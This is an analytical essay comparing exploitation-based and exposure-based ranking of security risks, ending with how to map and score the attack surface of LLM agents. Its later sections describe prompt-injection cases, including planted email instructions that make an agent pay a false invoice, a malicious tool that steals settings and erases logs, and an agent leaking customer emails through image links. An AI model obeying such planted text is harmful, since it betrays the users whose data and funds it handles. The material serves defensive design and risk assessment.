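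This is the best evidence for ranking by exploitation, but the test favours EPSS in two ways. The same partners supplied the attack data for training and testing, so EPSS isn't penalised in either for failing to predict attacks that their sensors tend to miss. The measures also count every attacked flaw equally. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* points out that EPSS estimates neither the impact of an exploit nor the effect of an organisation's own defences. The comparison therefore shows that EPSS predicts attempts far better than severity does, but not how much following EPSS would reduce an organisation's losses.

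### How complete the lists are

If attackers use many flaws that no list contains, a team that works from the lists will miss them. Before 2025 nobody had a way to estimate how many were missing. Mell and Spring proposed one, called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV). It combines a flaw's past EPSS scores into a probability that someone has already observed an exploit:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

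Here p₁ is the flaw's EPSS score at the start of its first 30-day window, p₂ the score at the start of the next, and so on. If the last window is shorter than 30 days, the calculation reduces its score in proportion. Each bracket is the chance that a window passes without an observed exploit, so their product is the chance that no exploit is observed in any window.

A flaw that is unlikely to be exploited in any one month can still be likely to have been exploited over many months. CVE-2023-1730 is a flaw in SupportCandy, a WordPress add-on. Its EPSS score, which estimates the chance of exploitation in the next month, started at zero and never rose above 0.16 in 20 windows. But its LEV, which estimates the chance that it has already been exploited, was 0.70. A team that looked only at the latest EPSS score, about 0.08, would have thought the flaw unimportant.

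Mell and Spring found several hundred flaws with a LEV of almost 1, many of them absent from the exploit lists they checked. Some may be missing because they fall outside a list's scope, as when CISA leaves out a product that the US government doesn't use. Others may be missing because the list's maintainers haven't heard of an attack. Scanners may also be constantly trying a flaw on systems whose owners have already patched it, which raises the EPSS score without any successful exploit.

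LEV can't replace the lists either. A team that selected every flaw with a LEV above 0.1 would still miss at least 40% of the flaws in KEV. Attackers will exploit many flaws that each have a very low probability of exploitation, because there are so many such flaws, and LEV can't be used to identify which ones. For a single ranking, Mell and Spring suggest giving each flaw the highest of three numbers: its current EPSS score, its LEV, and 1 if it is on an exploit list.

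LEV is described as a lower bound, on the grounds that an exploited flaw is more likely to be exploited again and EPSS ignores this. But the formula can also overestimate exploitation. Suppose 100 flaws are indistinguishable in the EPSS model's data, and attackers use the same five every month. An accurate EPSS score for each flaw would be 0.05. After 12 monthly windows, LEV would be 1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46 for each, implying that attackers had exploited about 46 of the flaws when they had exploited only five.

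This kind of error may be large in practice. Cyentia found that most of the exploited flaws seen in any month had appeared in the records before. LEV implied that exploitation had been observed for 39,925 of the 273,979 CVEs with scores in January 2025, almost three times the number Cyentia had found eight months earlier in the records behind EPSS. Missed attacks can't easily explain the difference, because EPSS predicts only what its partners observe. Mell and Spring warn that scores from older versions of EPSS contain more errors. When they used only flaws with version 3 scores throughout, the expected number fell to 1,006 of 66,125, or 1.5%. They also acknowledge that LEV's margin of error is unknown, and that the formula could amplify errors if it wrongly treats the windows as independent.

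A direct comparison gives firmer evidence of gaps. Cyentia checked the 1,117 flaws then in KEV against the EPSS partners' records and found exploitation activity for 705 of them. The partners had missed the other 412, although CISA had evidence that attackers had used them. The partners had also recorded attempts against thousands of flaws that KEV did not contain. Each source is incomplete, which supports using several together.

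### From attack counts to losses

The FAIR method uses loss-event frequency, the number of times a year that a threat causes a loss, to turn attack frequency into an expected financial loss. If a company expects 40 attempts a year on its payment system and 5% succeed, it should expect two losses a year, or $60,000 at an average of $30,000 each. A company with good records can instead calculate the frequency from its past losses. Six losses in three years also give a frequency of two a year. Using past losses is the most direct form of the frequency argument because they already reflect the company's defences, attackers and mistakes.

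An EPSS score is the chance that some partner will observe an attempt somewhere in the world, so it can't simply replace the number of attempts in this calculation. Most exploits don't spread far. Cyentia examined data from more than 100,000 organisations and found that half of exploited flaws never reached more than 0.02% of them. Fewer than 5% of exploited flaws reached more than one organisation in ten. A flaw with an EPSS score of 0.9 may therefore be very likely to be attacked somewhere but still very unlikely to affect a particular company.

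This strengthens the case for ranking by observed exploitation instead of trying to fix everything. But a company still needs to know whether it runs the affected product and whether an attacker can reach it.

### Why attackers leave most openings unused

Counts alone can't show whether unused flaws will stay unused. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) offer an economic reason to expect that many will. They start by asking why most internet users come to no harm in a given year, even though almost all of them have some weak link. This is puzzling if, as security experts often say, a system is only as strong as its weakest link because an attacker needs just one way in.

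Their answer is that criminals who attack in bulk must make a profit on average. Such an attacker spends money or time on every target but earns only from those where the attack works. The attack is worthwhile only if

share of targets where it succeeds × gain per success > cost per target

Florêncio and Herley give the example of bank customers who use their dog's name as a password. The weakness looks serious because anyone who knows the name can open the account, but a criminal who wanted to exploit it at scale would have to learn the names of a million people's dogs. Suppose learning each name costs $1 of effort, one customer in 1,000 uses it as a password, and each opened account yields $200. The criminal would spend $1 million to earn $200,000. The 1,000 customers with this weakness are safe because finding them would cost more than their accounts yield.

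A mass attacker faces the combined security effort of all the targets, so careful users indirectly protect careless ones by lowering the average return. A criminal with limited time also has no reason to use a slightly profitable attack while a more profitable one is available. Cyentia's data fit this account, since 38% of recorded attempts targeted flaws published more than ten years earlier. Attackers keep using exploits they already have as long as enough systems remain unpatched.

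One argument for ranking by frequency is that defenders can use attack records to infer which openings are profitable, which is hard to calculate directly. This applies best to criminals who target thousands of victims. A spy agency that wants one company's files will pay to research personal details such as the name of an employee's dog, and that kind of attack may be too rare to show up in the counts. Automation can also make unprofitable attacks profitable by lowering the cost per target, in which case past counts would be a poor guide.

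### What counting can do for LLM agents

LLM agents depend on ordinary software, and flaws in that software get CVE identifiers. In September 2026 CISA added seven exploited flaws to KEV, as reported in eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). The affected products included LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to different models, and Starlette, a Python framework for building web services. In November CISA listed a flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images. AI agents had exploited the flaw to gain full control of a machine before a fix was known, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026).

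Counting observed exploits works well for flaws of this kind because each affects particular versions of a named product and can usually be fixed with an update. EPSS scores every published CVE, so a team can check its agents' components against KEV and the EPSS scores and patch the most urgent first. It would be a mistake to neglect these known attacks because prompt injection is newer. An attacker who controls the gateway may be able to read every prompt that passes through it without manipulating the model.

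Some prompt injection flaws also get identifiers. In 2025 Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to EchoLeak, a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract a user's data by sending a specially written email. Microsoft ran the product, could change it and accepted that it was at fault, so the flaw had a definite place in the CVE catalogue and received an EPSS score.

Most agents that organisations assemble themselves are different. Suppose a company connects a model to its inbox and its payment system, and a hidden instruction in an email makes the agent pay a false invoice. The weakness lies in the company's decision to combine the three. It doesn't fit a CVE entry because, as Lambros noted, no product version is at fault. Without a CVE identifier, the weakness gets no EPSS or LEV score, and it can't enter KEV however often attackers use it. A team that sorts its work by these scores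 would therefore leave the payment agent off its list entirely, rather than rank it near the bottom.

The same problem affects excessive agency, which also comes from a company's own choices. Risks from outside suppliers fit the CVE system better, since a tampered package has a name and a version. So even if every case were reported, the CVE catalogue could record a larger share of the harm in some of OWASP's ten categories than in others.

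Defenders of counting can reply that the catalogue is at fault, not their method. EPSS can score a flaw that nobody has yet attacked because it resembles flaws with a known history. A similar model could in principle score agent designs, such as "reads email from strangers and can send payments". It would need a standard way to describe those designs, sensors that recognise planted instructions, and enough dated attacks to learn from. Khodayari and colleagues' web search for planted instructions shows that researchers can count some attempts without CVE identifiers, but it doesn't record which agents followed the instructions or what losses resulted.

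Florêncio and Herley's argument supports a second reply in defense of ranking by frequency, which is that prompt injection may be rare because it seldom pays. Suppose an attacker spends $500 planting instructions that agents read 100,000 times. If 1% of those readings lead an agent to comply, and one in 100 of the compliant agents can make a payment of $20, the attacker earns $200, loses money overall, and would do better stealing passwords. The low count would then be accurate, and a low rank for mass attacks would be justified. But if one in ten of the compliant agents could make that payment, the same campaign would earn $2,000, even though the model would be no easier to fool.

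## The case for ranking by exposure in ordinary software

Developers can rank a product's risks by exposure before anyone attacks it, just as a company can check in advance which of its agents can make payments. On the day a product goes on sale, its exploit count is zero, and so is the count for every other design the developers considered, so the counts can't help them choose between designs. By the time attacks have produced a usable record, customers depend on the product and changing its design is expensive. But the developers can see from the start which parts of each design an outsider could reach, and they can close some of them.

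A system's attack surface is the set of entry points, exit points and stored data through which someone can attack it. Developers can measure it or map it in a diagram.

### Microsoft's Relative Attack Surface Quotient

Michael Howard, who worked on Windows security at Microsoft, argued in *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface* (2003) that products will always contain some flaws, because programmers make mistakes and attackers invent methods that nobody foresaw. He added that many users fail to install patches. Nobody can attack a feature that isn't running, so a company that ships rarely used features switched off protects its customers from flaws in those features that nobody has found yet. Ranking flaws by exploitation can't provide this protection, because only known flaws can be ranked.

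Howard's group wanted to know how much more secure the next version of a product would be than the one on sale. They went through old vulnerabilities in Windows and listed 17 features that attackers tended to use, such as open network sockets, guest accounts, and services that run with full control of the machine. They gave each feature a weight, from 0.1 for a low threat to 1.0 for a severe one. A machine's Relative Attack Surface Quotient (RASQ) is the sum of the weights on that machine.

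| Version of Windows | Score |
|---|---|
| NT 4 | 316.9 |
| NT 4 with the Option Pack, which adds a web server | 597.9 |
| 2000, which includes a web server by default | 348.9 |
| XP | 189.5 |
| XP with its firewall on | 124.4 |
| Server 2003 | 173.9 |
| Server 2003 with its web server on | 188.8 |

Adding the web server raised NT 4's score by 281 points but Server 2003's by only 15. Microsoft had redesigned the web server between the two releases, and Howard could report the improvement before attackers had time to test it.

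In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing added three scripting features to the list and published the weights. An installed service counts for 0.4, plus 0.8 if it starts by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator privileges, so the most dangerous kind of service counts about five times as much as the least dangerous. They preferred this to counting bugs because a bug count leaves out undiscovered flaws that an attacker may use.

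They also measured machines set up according to Microsoft's security checklists. The score of NT 4 with a web server fell from 598.3 to 395.4. It was bound to fall, because the checklists mostly switch off features that RASQ counts. Stronger evidence is that the Code Red worm, which spread through Microsoft's web server, did not affect machines set up this way.

Howard and colleagues warn against relying on the total. It adds up things with different units, so a machine with many open sockets and no weak accounts can score the same as one with many weak accounts and no open sockets. It also ignores combinations of features, so a socket belonging to an administrator's service counts the same as one belonging to an ordinary user's, although the first is more dangerous. The total isn't easy to reproduce either. Their figure for Windows 2000 is 342.2, lower than Howard's 348.9, even though they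 added features with positive weights, which can only raise a sum. Either the test machine or the weights must have changed.

A deeper problem for the exposure argument is that Howard took his list of features from past attacks. RASQ could rate a new version of Windows because older versions had a long history of attacks. The developers of a new kind of product would have no such list.

### Manadhata and Wing's metric

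Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, developed a metric that needs no attack history. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, start from the observation that many attacks work by sending data into a program or getting data out of it. An assessor therefore looks for three kinds of resource:

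- Methods are the routines that make up a program. A method that receives data from outside is an entry point, and one that sends data out is an exit point. If a method receives outside data only through another method, it is an indirect entry point.
- Channels are the connections, such as network sockets, through which outsiders communicate with the program.
- Untrusted data items are files and other stored data that the program shares with its surroundings. An attacker could change a settings file, for example, and wait for the program to read it.

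The metric leaves out attacks that use none of these, such as working out a secret from how long a calculation takes.

Some openings matter more than others, so each resource counts in proportion to the harm it allows and in inverse proportion to the work of reaching it:

contribution = damage potential / effort

For a method, damage potential depends on its privileges, because an attacker who takes over a method gains whatever powers it has. Effort depends on the access rights that an attacker must first obtain. The assessor puts both in order, from low to high, and chooses numbers to match. The result is a triple:

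attack surface = (sum over methods, sum over channels, sum over data items)

Keeping the three sums apart avoids RASQ's problem of adding unlike things.

Manadhata and colleagues compared two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus, which let people read their email from different devices. To find the methods, they searched the source code for calls to standard functions that read or write data. They then ran each server to see which channels and files it used. They gave root, the account with full control of a Unix machine, a damage potential of 5. Some of Courier's methods run as root. They gave a 4 to the special account that Cyrus runs under, which can open every user's mail, and a 3 to an ordinary user's account.

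| Server | Privileges of the method | Who can reach it | Methods | Damage potential / effort | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | Root | Anyone | 56 | 5 / 1 | 280.0 |
| Courier | Root | Logged-in users | 31 | 5 / 3 | 51.7 |
| Courier | Ordinary user | Logged-in users | 142 | 3 / 3 | 142.0 |
| Cyrus | Special account | Anyone | 40 | 4 / 1 | 160.0 |
| Cyrus | Special account | Anonymous users | 35 | 4 / 1 | 140.0 |
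| Cyrus | Special account | Logged-in users | 35 | 4 / 3 | 46.7 |
| Cyrus | Special account | Administrators | 37 | 4 / 4 | 37.0 |

These add up to 473.7 for Courier and 383.7 for Cyrus. (The printed total for Courier is 522, which doesn't match its own terms, but the order of the two servers is the same.)

Courier has two channels that anyone on the network can reach, which count 1 each, and a local one that counts a quarter, for a total of 2.25. Cyrus has one more network channel, which users use to edit their mail filters, so it scores 3.25. For stored files, effort runs from 1 for a file anyone can use to 5 for one only root can use, and each file counts as 1 divided by its effort. Courier's total is 74/5 + 13/3 + 53/1 = 72.1, and Cyrus's is 50/5 + 26/4 + 50/1 = 66.5.

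| | Methods | Channels | Data items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 473.7 | 2.25 | 72.1 |
| Cyrus | 383.7 | 3.25 | 66.5 |

Neither server is better on all three. Cyrus is the better choice for an administrator who fears an attacker taking control of the whole machine, and Courier is better for one who worries most about open network connections.

The figures are perhaps more useful to Courier's developers than to its buyers. The 56 root methods that anyone can reach make up a quarter of Courier's methods but 59% of its score. If the developers could run those methods with an ordinary user's privileges, the methods' contribution would drop from 280 to 168, and Courier's total would fall to 361.7, lower than Cyrus's. The developers could learn this without waiting for an attack or knowing whether any of the 56 methods contains a flaw.

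### Threat modelling with diagrams

Many development teams look for the same openings without calculating a score. In threat modelling, a team draws a diagram of its system and works through what an attacker could do to each part. OWASP's *Attack Surface Analysis Cheat Sheet* suggests starting with "a picture and notes". The team spends a few hours reading the design documents from an attacker's point of view, then searches the source code for points of entry and exit. In a large application, it can group similar entry points and count each type, which is enough to notice when a new release is much more open to attack than the last.

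The team usually draws a data-flow diagram, which shows the people and outside systems that use the software, the processes that handle data, the places that store it, and arrows for the data moving between them. The team then adds trust boundaries, which are lines between parts of the system that it trusts to different degrees. For each arrow that crosses a boundary, the team asks whether someone could fake the sender, change the data, read it, block it or use it to gain extra privileges.

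Suppose an online shop's web page sends the server an order containing the product's name and price. The order crosses a trust boundary, because the customer controls the browser and the shop controls the server. A customer could therefore change the price from $900 to $1 before sending it. The shop can prevent this by having the server ignore the price it receives and look up its own. A team can find this fault on a whiteboard before writing any code, even if no customer has ever tried the trick.

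Manadhata and Wing's metric would miss the fault because it scores a channel by its type and who can reach it. The shop's channel would get the same score whether or not the server checked the price. The diagram lets the team consider what the data mean, but it produces a list of worries rather than a number. A company with forty systems would still have to judge which worries are worst before it could use the diagrams to rank the systems.

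### How well the metrics have held up

To test their assumptions, Manadhata and colleagues surveyed 20 experienced Linux administrators. Nineteen agreed that methods and channels belong in a measure of the attack surface, and 17 agreed that data does too. Fourteen agreed that the ratio of damage potential to effort indicates how likely attackers are to use a resource, and four disagreed. The administrators were divided on whether the type of channel or file affects the damage.

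The researchers also examined 110 bulletins, published between January 2004 and February 2006, in which Microsoft announced flaws and their patches. These yielded 202 observations because many bulletins covered several flaws or rated a flaw differently for different versions of Windows. Flaws in methods with higher privileges had higher severity ratings, and flaws that required more access rights had lower ones. Both relationships were statistically significant.

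Neither test involved attacks. The survey measured opinion, and Microsoft based its severity ratings on a flaw's impact and the difficulty of exploiting it, which are nearly the same as damage potential and effort. The bulletins therefore show that Microsoft's raters and the Carnegie Mellon researchers judged flaws in similar ways. Severity scores such as CVSS predict exploitation only weakly, so agreement with Microsoft's ratings is weak evidence about what attackers do.

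*Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Two FTP Daemons*, by Manadhata, Wing and colleagues, compares two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD. Wu-FTPD had the larger attack surface for methods, about 392 against 322. It also had more vulnerability reports in each of three databases, by 1 to 0, 4 to 2 and 7 to 3. But this is only one pair of programs, so a random guess would have had a 50% chance of picking the right one. Vulnerability counts are also an odd test of the metric. Manadhata and colleagues write in their 2007 report that a large attack surface does not imply many vulnerabilities, only that attackers can exploit whatever vulnerabilities exist with less effort and more damage. Testing that would require records of attacks, which they left for future work.

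The most persuasive evidence comes from two worms, Sasser and Zotob. Sasser exploited a flaw in a Windows interface that accepted requests from other machines. Anyone could reach the interface in Windows 2000 and XP, but Microsoft had restricted it to local administrators in Server 2003 to reduce the attack surface, so Sasser did not affect that version. A similar restriction on another interface protected XP and Server 2003 from Zotob. In both cases Microsoft had reduced the exposure before the attack. Manadhata and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, which is fair, because nobody counted the restrictions Microsoft imposed on interfaces that no worm tried to use.

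### Weights, missing openings and attackers' motives

Critics of these metrics can object that the weights are a matter of judgement and may decide the result. Manadhata and colleagues tested this by varying the gaps between the values assigned to levels of privilege and access. When they gave root a damage potential of 7, ProFTPD's special account 5 and an ordinary user 3, and set the effort for a logged-in user at 18, Wu-FTPD had the larger attack surface for methods, by 444.6 to 349.7. When they changed the damage potentials to 37, 20 and 3 and the effort to 7, ProFTPD had the larger surface, by 1,785.3 to 1,672.1. Both sets of values put the privileges in the same order, so an assessor who favoured one server could have chosen weights to suit it.

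The problem is smaller in other comparisons. Courier had the larger surface for methods under almost every combination of weights, because it had so many more entry and exit points than Cyrus. For channels the weights didn't matter, since Cyrus opened every kind of channel that Courier did and one more. Closing an opening without adding another also lowers the score under any positive weights, so developers can trust the metric to show that they have reduced the exposure of their own product. A buyer comparing two products should check whether the ranking stays the same under other reasonable weights.

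A lower score doesn't always mean better security, however. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) gives the example of uninstalling a security program. The program has entry points, so removing it shrinks the attack surface but leaves the machine less protected.

Assessors may also miss openings. Manadhata and colleagues had no tool that could trace all the indirect entry points, so their scores are too low by an unknown amount. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) notes that attempts to measure attack surfaces had relied on manual work or on differing definitions of the term. *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces* (2021) used vulnerability records to list attack surface components, 254 of which were new to the literature. Earlier studies had covered only 6.7% of the code-level components it found. An exposure ranking can therefore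 be incomplete, much as lists of exploited flaws are, and in this case records of past flaws helped to find what was missing.

The most important objection for ranking is that a count of openings ignores whether attackers would find them worth using. Florêncio and Herley's economic argument implies that criminals leave most openings alone because the returns are too low. Manadhata and colleagues deliberately leave out attackers' behaviour. Their "effort" covers only the work of gaining access rights, not the cost of finding victims or turning stolen data into money, and their "damage" is technical, not financial.

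They defend this choice by arguing that a measure based on the system's design stays valid whoever the attacker is. *A Survey on Security Metrics* gives this view some support. It discusses a proposal to count only the part of the surface that attackers have already used, and warns that they may use other parts in future. The defence works well when the systems are alike. Two mail servers that could do the same job in the same company would attract much the same attackers, so leaving the attackers out changes little. But if a payroll system is compared with the canteen's menu page, the payroll system could have fewer openings and still be the one criminals want. Howard and colleagues allow for this by restricting comparisons to systems that face the same threats, and they call it a big mistake to compare the scores of Windows and Linux. A security team that ranks all its company's risks has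 to compare unlike systems, however, so it needs a separate estimate of attackers' interest.

### Herley's unfalsifiability argument

Cormac Herley, who co-wrote that economic argument, later made the more general objection that a successful attack can show that a system is insecure, but nothing can show that it is secure, because an attack may still come later (*Unfalsifiability of security claims*, 2016). No observation can therefore refute the claim that a protective measure is necessary.

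Let Y be the set of systems that will never come to harm, and suppose someone claims that every system in Y has a certain protection, X. To refute the claim, a critic would have to find a system in Y that lacks X. But nobody can observe that a system is in Y, since that would mean observing its whole future. Herley used a six-letter password at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble, but that doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are insecure.

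Weaker claims have similar problems. The claim that harm *can* happen without X is true but uninformative, because it means only that whatever X doesn't prevent remains possible. The claim that X *improves* security is hard to refute. Researchers could compare people who use X with people who don't, but if the two groups fare equally well, a supporter of X can always explain the result away. X may be a backup that matters only when the main defence fails, attackers may not have discovered the weakness yet, or the attack may be too rare to show up. If it hits one user in a million each year, a study would probably have to follow millions of users for several years to detect a difference.

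Herley concludes that security advice keeps growing because new attacks give people reasons to add measures, but no evidence gives them a reason to drop one. The list can become impossible to follow. A person with 100 accounts who used a different strong password for each, as advised, would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of pi. The argument also undermines ranking, because if no outcome can count against a measure, people can rank measures only by how plausible they find the assumptions behind them.

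Exposure rankings can be criticized because their warnings are hard to refute. If an assessor warns that Cyrus is insecure because of its extra network channel, ten years without an attack through that channel would not refute the warning. The assessor can prove that the channel is open, but predicting harm from it also requires an assumption about attackers. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should improve through counterexamples, as theories do in Karl Popper's philosophy of science. That process works for claims that a system is safe, because a successful attack refutes them, but it offers no way to correct an excessive warning.

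Herley's partial remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. If those conditions arise and the outcomes are the same with and without the measure, the claim is false. Some claims about exposure can be restated this way. The unfalsifiable claim "restricting this interface makes Windows more secure" can become "if a worm attacks a flaw in this interface, it will infect fewer of the machines that restrict it", which can be tested. A claim of this kind held up when the Sasser worm spread. But a ranking depends on the likelihood of such a worm as well as the size of the effect, and Herley's remedy doesn't help a team estimate that likelihood.

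How much an untestable claim matters also depends on the burden of acting on it. Herley argues that waste is less serious when most of a measure's burden falls once, upfront, and more serious when it recurs, as with password rules that people must follow every day. Many reductions in attack surface require mostly one-time work. If a developer switches off a rarely used service that no attacker would ever have targeted, the mistake wastes a little programming time and inconveniences the few people who have to switch it back on.

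## Measuring the exposure of an LLM agent

A team can map an agent's attack surface much as it would map a mail server's. The entry points are the channels that carry untrusted text, the exit points are the tools that send data or change something, and the stored data is any memory the agent keeps between sessions. The main difference is that the agent has a known flaw, because the model may treat any text it reads as an instruction. An open socket on a mail server does harm only if the program behind it has a flaw, and usually nobody knows whether it does. For the agent, the team still has to find out who can write to each channel and what the agent could do after following a planted instruction.

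### Why a full fix is unlikely

This reasoning would stop applying if developers could remove the flaw, as they largely did with SQL injection. In December 2025 David C argued that they may never remove it from LLMs, and that security staff who treat prompt injection as a new kind of SQL injection will defend against it badly. SQL injection attacks, first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. After a decade of leaks, developers adopted safer defaults, made possible by parameterised queries, and the attack became rare. LLMs have no equivalent to parameterised queries, and filters, labels and training only impose a distinction between instructions and data that the model's design lacks.

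David C prefers to compare prompt injection to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its access. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but an LLM is "inherently confusable", so its owner has to limit what it can do when confused. One rule is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. A company wouldn't let a stranger use its payment system, so an agent reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to use it either. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit an LLM.

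This argument, like the mathematical one by Pant and colleagues, is about guarantees rather than how often attacks succeed. It gives teams a reason to list every path from an outsider's text to a harmful action, but it doesn't help them rank those paths by likelihood. It also applies equally to every agent built on an LLM.

### Who can write to each channel

Channels differ in who can use them. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) distinguish between attackers who control content an agent may later read and attackers who tamper with its tools. The first kind of access often takes no effort, while the second usually takes some work. The table lists the main channels.

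| Channel | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who knows or guesses the address |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and anyone who can post a comment or review there |
| Shared documents | Everyone with editing rights, and the author of any outside file that an employee saves there |
| Calendar entries | Colleagues with access, and often anyone who can send an invitation |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's developer, or someone who has taken over the developer's account |
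| Tool results | The tool's operator, and whoever wrote the data that the tool returns |
| Stored memory | The agent itself, which may save text from any other channel |
| Images | Anyone who can place a picture in one of the other channels |

Email is the easiest channel for an attacker to use. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can simply email the agent and tell it what to do.

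A tool description is a short text from which the model learns what a tool does and how to call it. These descriptions are easy to overlook because users rarely see them. Many agents receive them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. In one attack scenario from OWASP, a malicious server offers a tool called "SystemMonitor" that copies out the machine's settings and instructs the agent to clean up temporary logs, which would delete the evidence of the theft.

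Even a trustworthy tool can return text written by strangers, such as bug reports. Willison describes a 2025 demonstration in which researchers used such text to attack Salesforce's sales agent. They typed instructions into a company website's form for potential customers. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent put customers' email addresses into the web address of an image. Loading the image sent the addresses to the researchers, so images can carry data out as well as bring content in.

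A saved instruction can outlast the channel it came through, so a team that closes a channel should also check what the agent saved from it.

The inputs an assessor should check depend on the agent's job. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) surveyed 100 agents and found that those running computer infrastructure read log files, and that outsiders can often get text into a log just by sending a request to the server. Agents that analyse company data read database rows and column descriptions. An assessor who checked only email and the web would miss both kinds of input.

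### Two yes-or-no tests

Once a team has a list of channels, the simplest test is to ask whether the agent combines certain abilities. Willison calls three of them the "lethal trifecta":

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control;
- the ability to communicate with the outside world in a way that could carry data out.

To steal data by indirect prompt injection, an attacker has to get an instruction to the agent, the agent has to have access to something worth stealing, and the stolen data have to get out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft, even if the model follows the attacker's instruction. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such attacks, and notes that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which the data got out.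 But a vendor can't do this for users who combine tools from several sources. One tool may read private files and another may load web pages, and neither tool's vendor knows about the other tool.

Willison considers the outward connection the easiest of the three to restrict without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI took this approach in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal accounts in June 2026. The mode limits outgoing network requests, but the model can still read planted instructions and be misled by them.

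Willison distrusts filters that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. This objection is weaker for newer models. Willison reports that in a test commissioned in July 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its models. He would like more independent confirmation, and doubts that the same protection would stop a malicious software package that the agent installs during its normal work.

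The trifecta is a test for data theft, and some other harms need only two of its parts. An agent that can pay emailed invoices but has no access to private data passes the test, yet an instruction planted in an email could make it pay a false invoice.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case with broader categories. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

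- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

The payment agent has all three properties, since the payment system is sensitive and a payment changes state. A session lasts until the agent restarts with an empty context, which contains none of the text it read before. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check.

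Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant, Email-Bot. A spam message tells the bot to collect the user's inbox and forward it to the attacker. Developers could prevent this in three ways. They could let the bot read messages only from trusted senders, which removes A. They could run it in a test environment with no real data, which removes B. Or they could let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft, which limits C. The first and third are practical for an office, but both restrict features users wanted.

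An agent's properties can also change during a session. It might start by searching the web with no access to internal systems, then permanently lose its outward connections before it gains access to those systems. It still has A because the web text remains in its context, but it has exchanged C for B.

Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, or milder effects of injection such as a false statement in a summary. It also warns that users may confirm a request without reading it.

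### Scores for flaws and for whole agents

A yes-or-no test can't put forty agents in order, so several projects have tried to produce numbers. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from the CVSS severity score of a flaw and raises it according to the abilities of the agent that contains it. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. An assessor scores the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors:

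- acting without human approval;
- the breadth and power of its tools;
- control by natural language;
- use of information about its surroundings;
- unpredictable behaviour;
- decisions that are hard to trace;
- lasting memory;
- the ability to change identity or role;
- work with other agents;
- the ability to change its own tools or code.

The score then follows from two equations:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier

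AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working demonstration, and 0.50 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The assessor can calculate a CVSS score for a hypothetical scenario, and so can use AIVSS to rate a company's own payment agent even though it has no CVE identifier.

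Three of the worked examples in OWASP's document show a difficulty. All three use a multiplier of 0.97 and assume weak defences.

| Scenario | CVSS | Sum of factors | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions make an agent infect internal systems | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| An agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| A crafted message makes other agents fail | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |

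The CVSS scores span 2.3 points and the AIVSS scores only 0.5. This follows from the formula. If k is the sum of factors divided by 10, times the threat multiplier, the score before mitigation equals

(1 − k) × CVSS + 10k

For the second and third scenarios, k is 0.776, so a one-point difference in CVSS score shrinks to 0.22. The more abilities an agent has, the closer the scores of all its flaws come to 10. OWASP advises treating scores in the same severity band as equivalent. All three examples fall in the critical band, from 9.0 to 10, although their CVSS scores fell in two different bands.

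Evidence of real attacks also adds little to the score once a demonstration exists. If attackers began using the flaw in the third scenario, its unrounded score would rise from 9.35 to 9.42. OWASP justifies the small increase by arguing that anyone can reuse an injection written in plain language. Strong defences have a larger effect. They lower any score by a third, so even a flaw that would otherwise score 10 drops to 6.7, in the medium band. OWASP describes that reduction as provisional and plans to adjust it using data from organisations that apply the system.

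Hashemi Natanzi and Tang rate a deployment instead of a flaw. They describe a deployment by its model, the way it assembles text for the model, its data sources, its tools, the authority people have delegated to it and the human oversight it receives. Two systems with the same model can differ in the other five respects. Risk is then

R = f(E, F, I, D, O)

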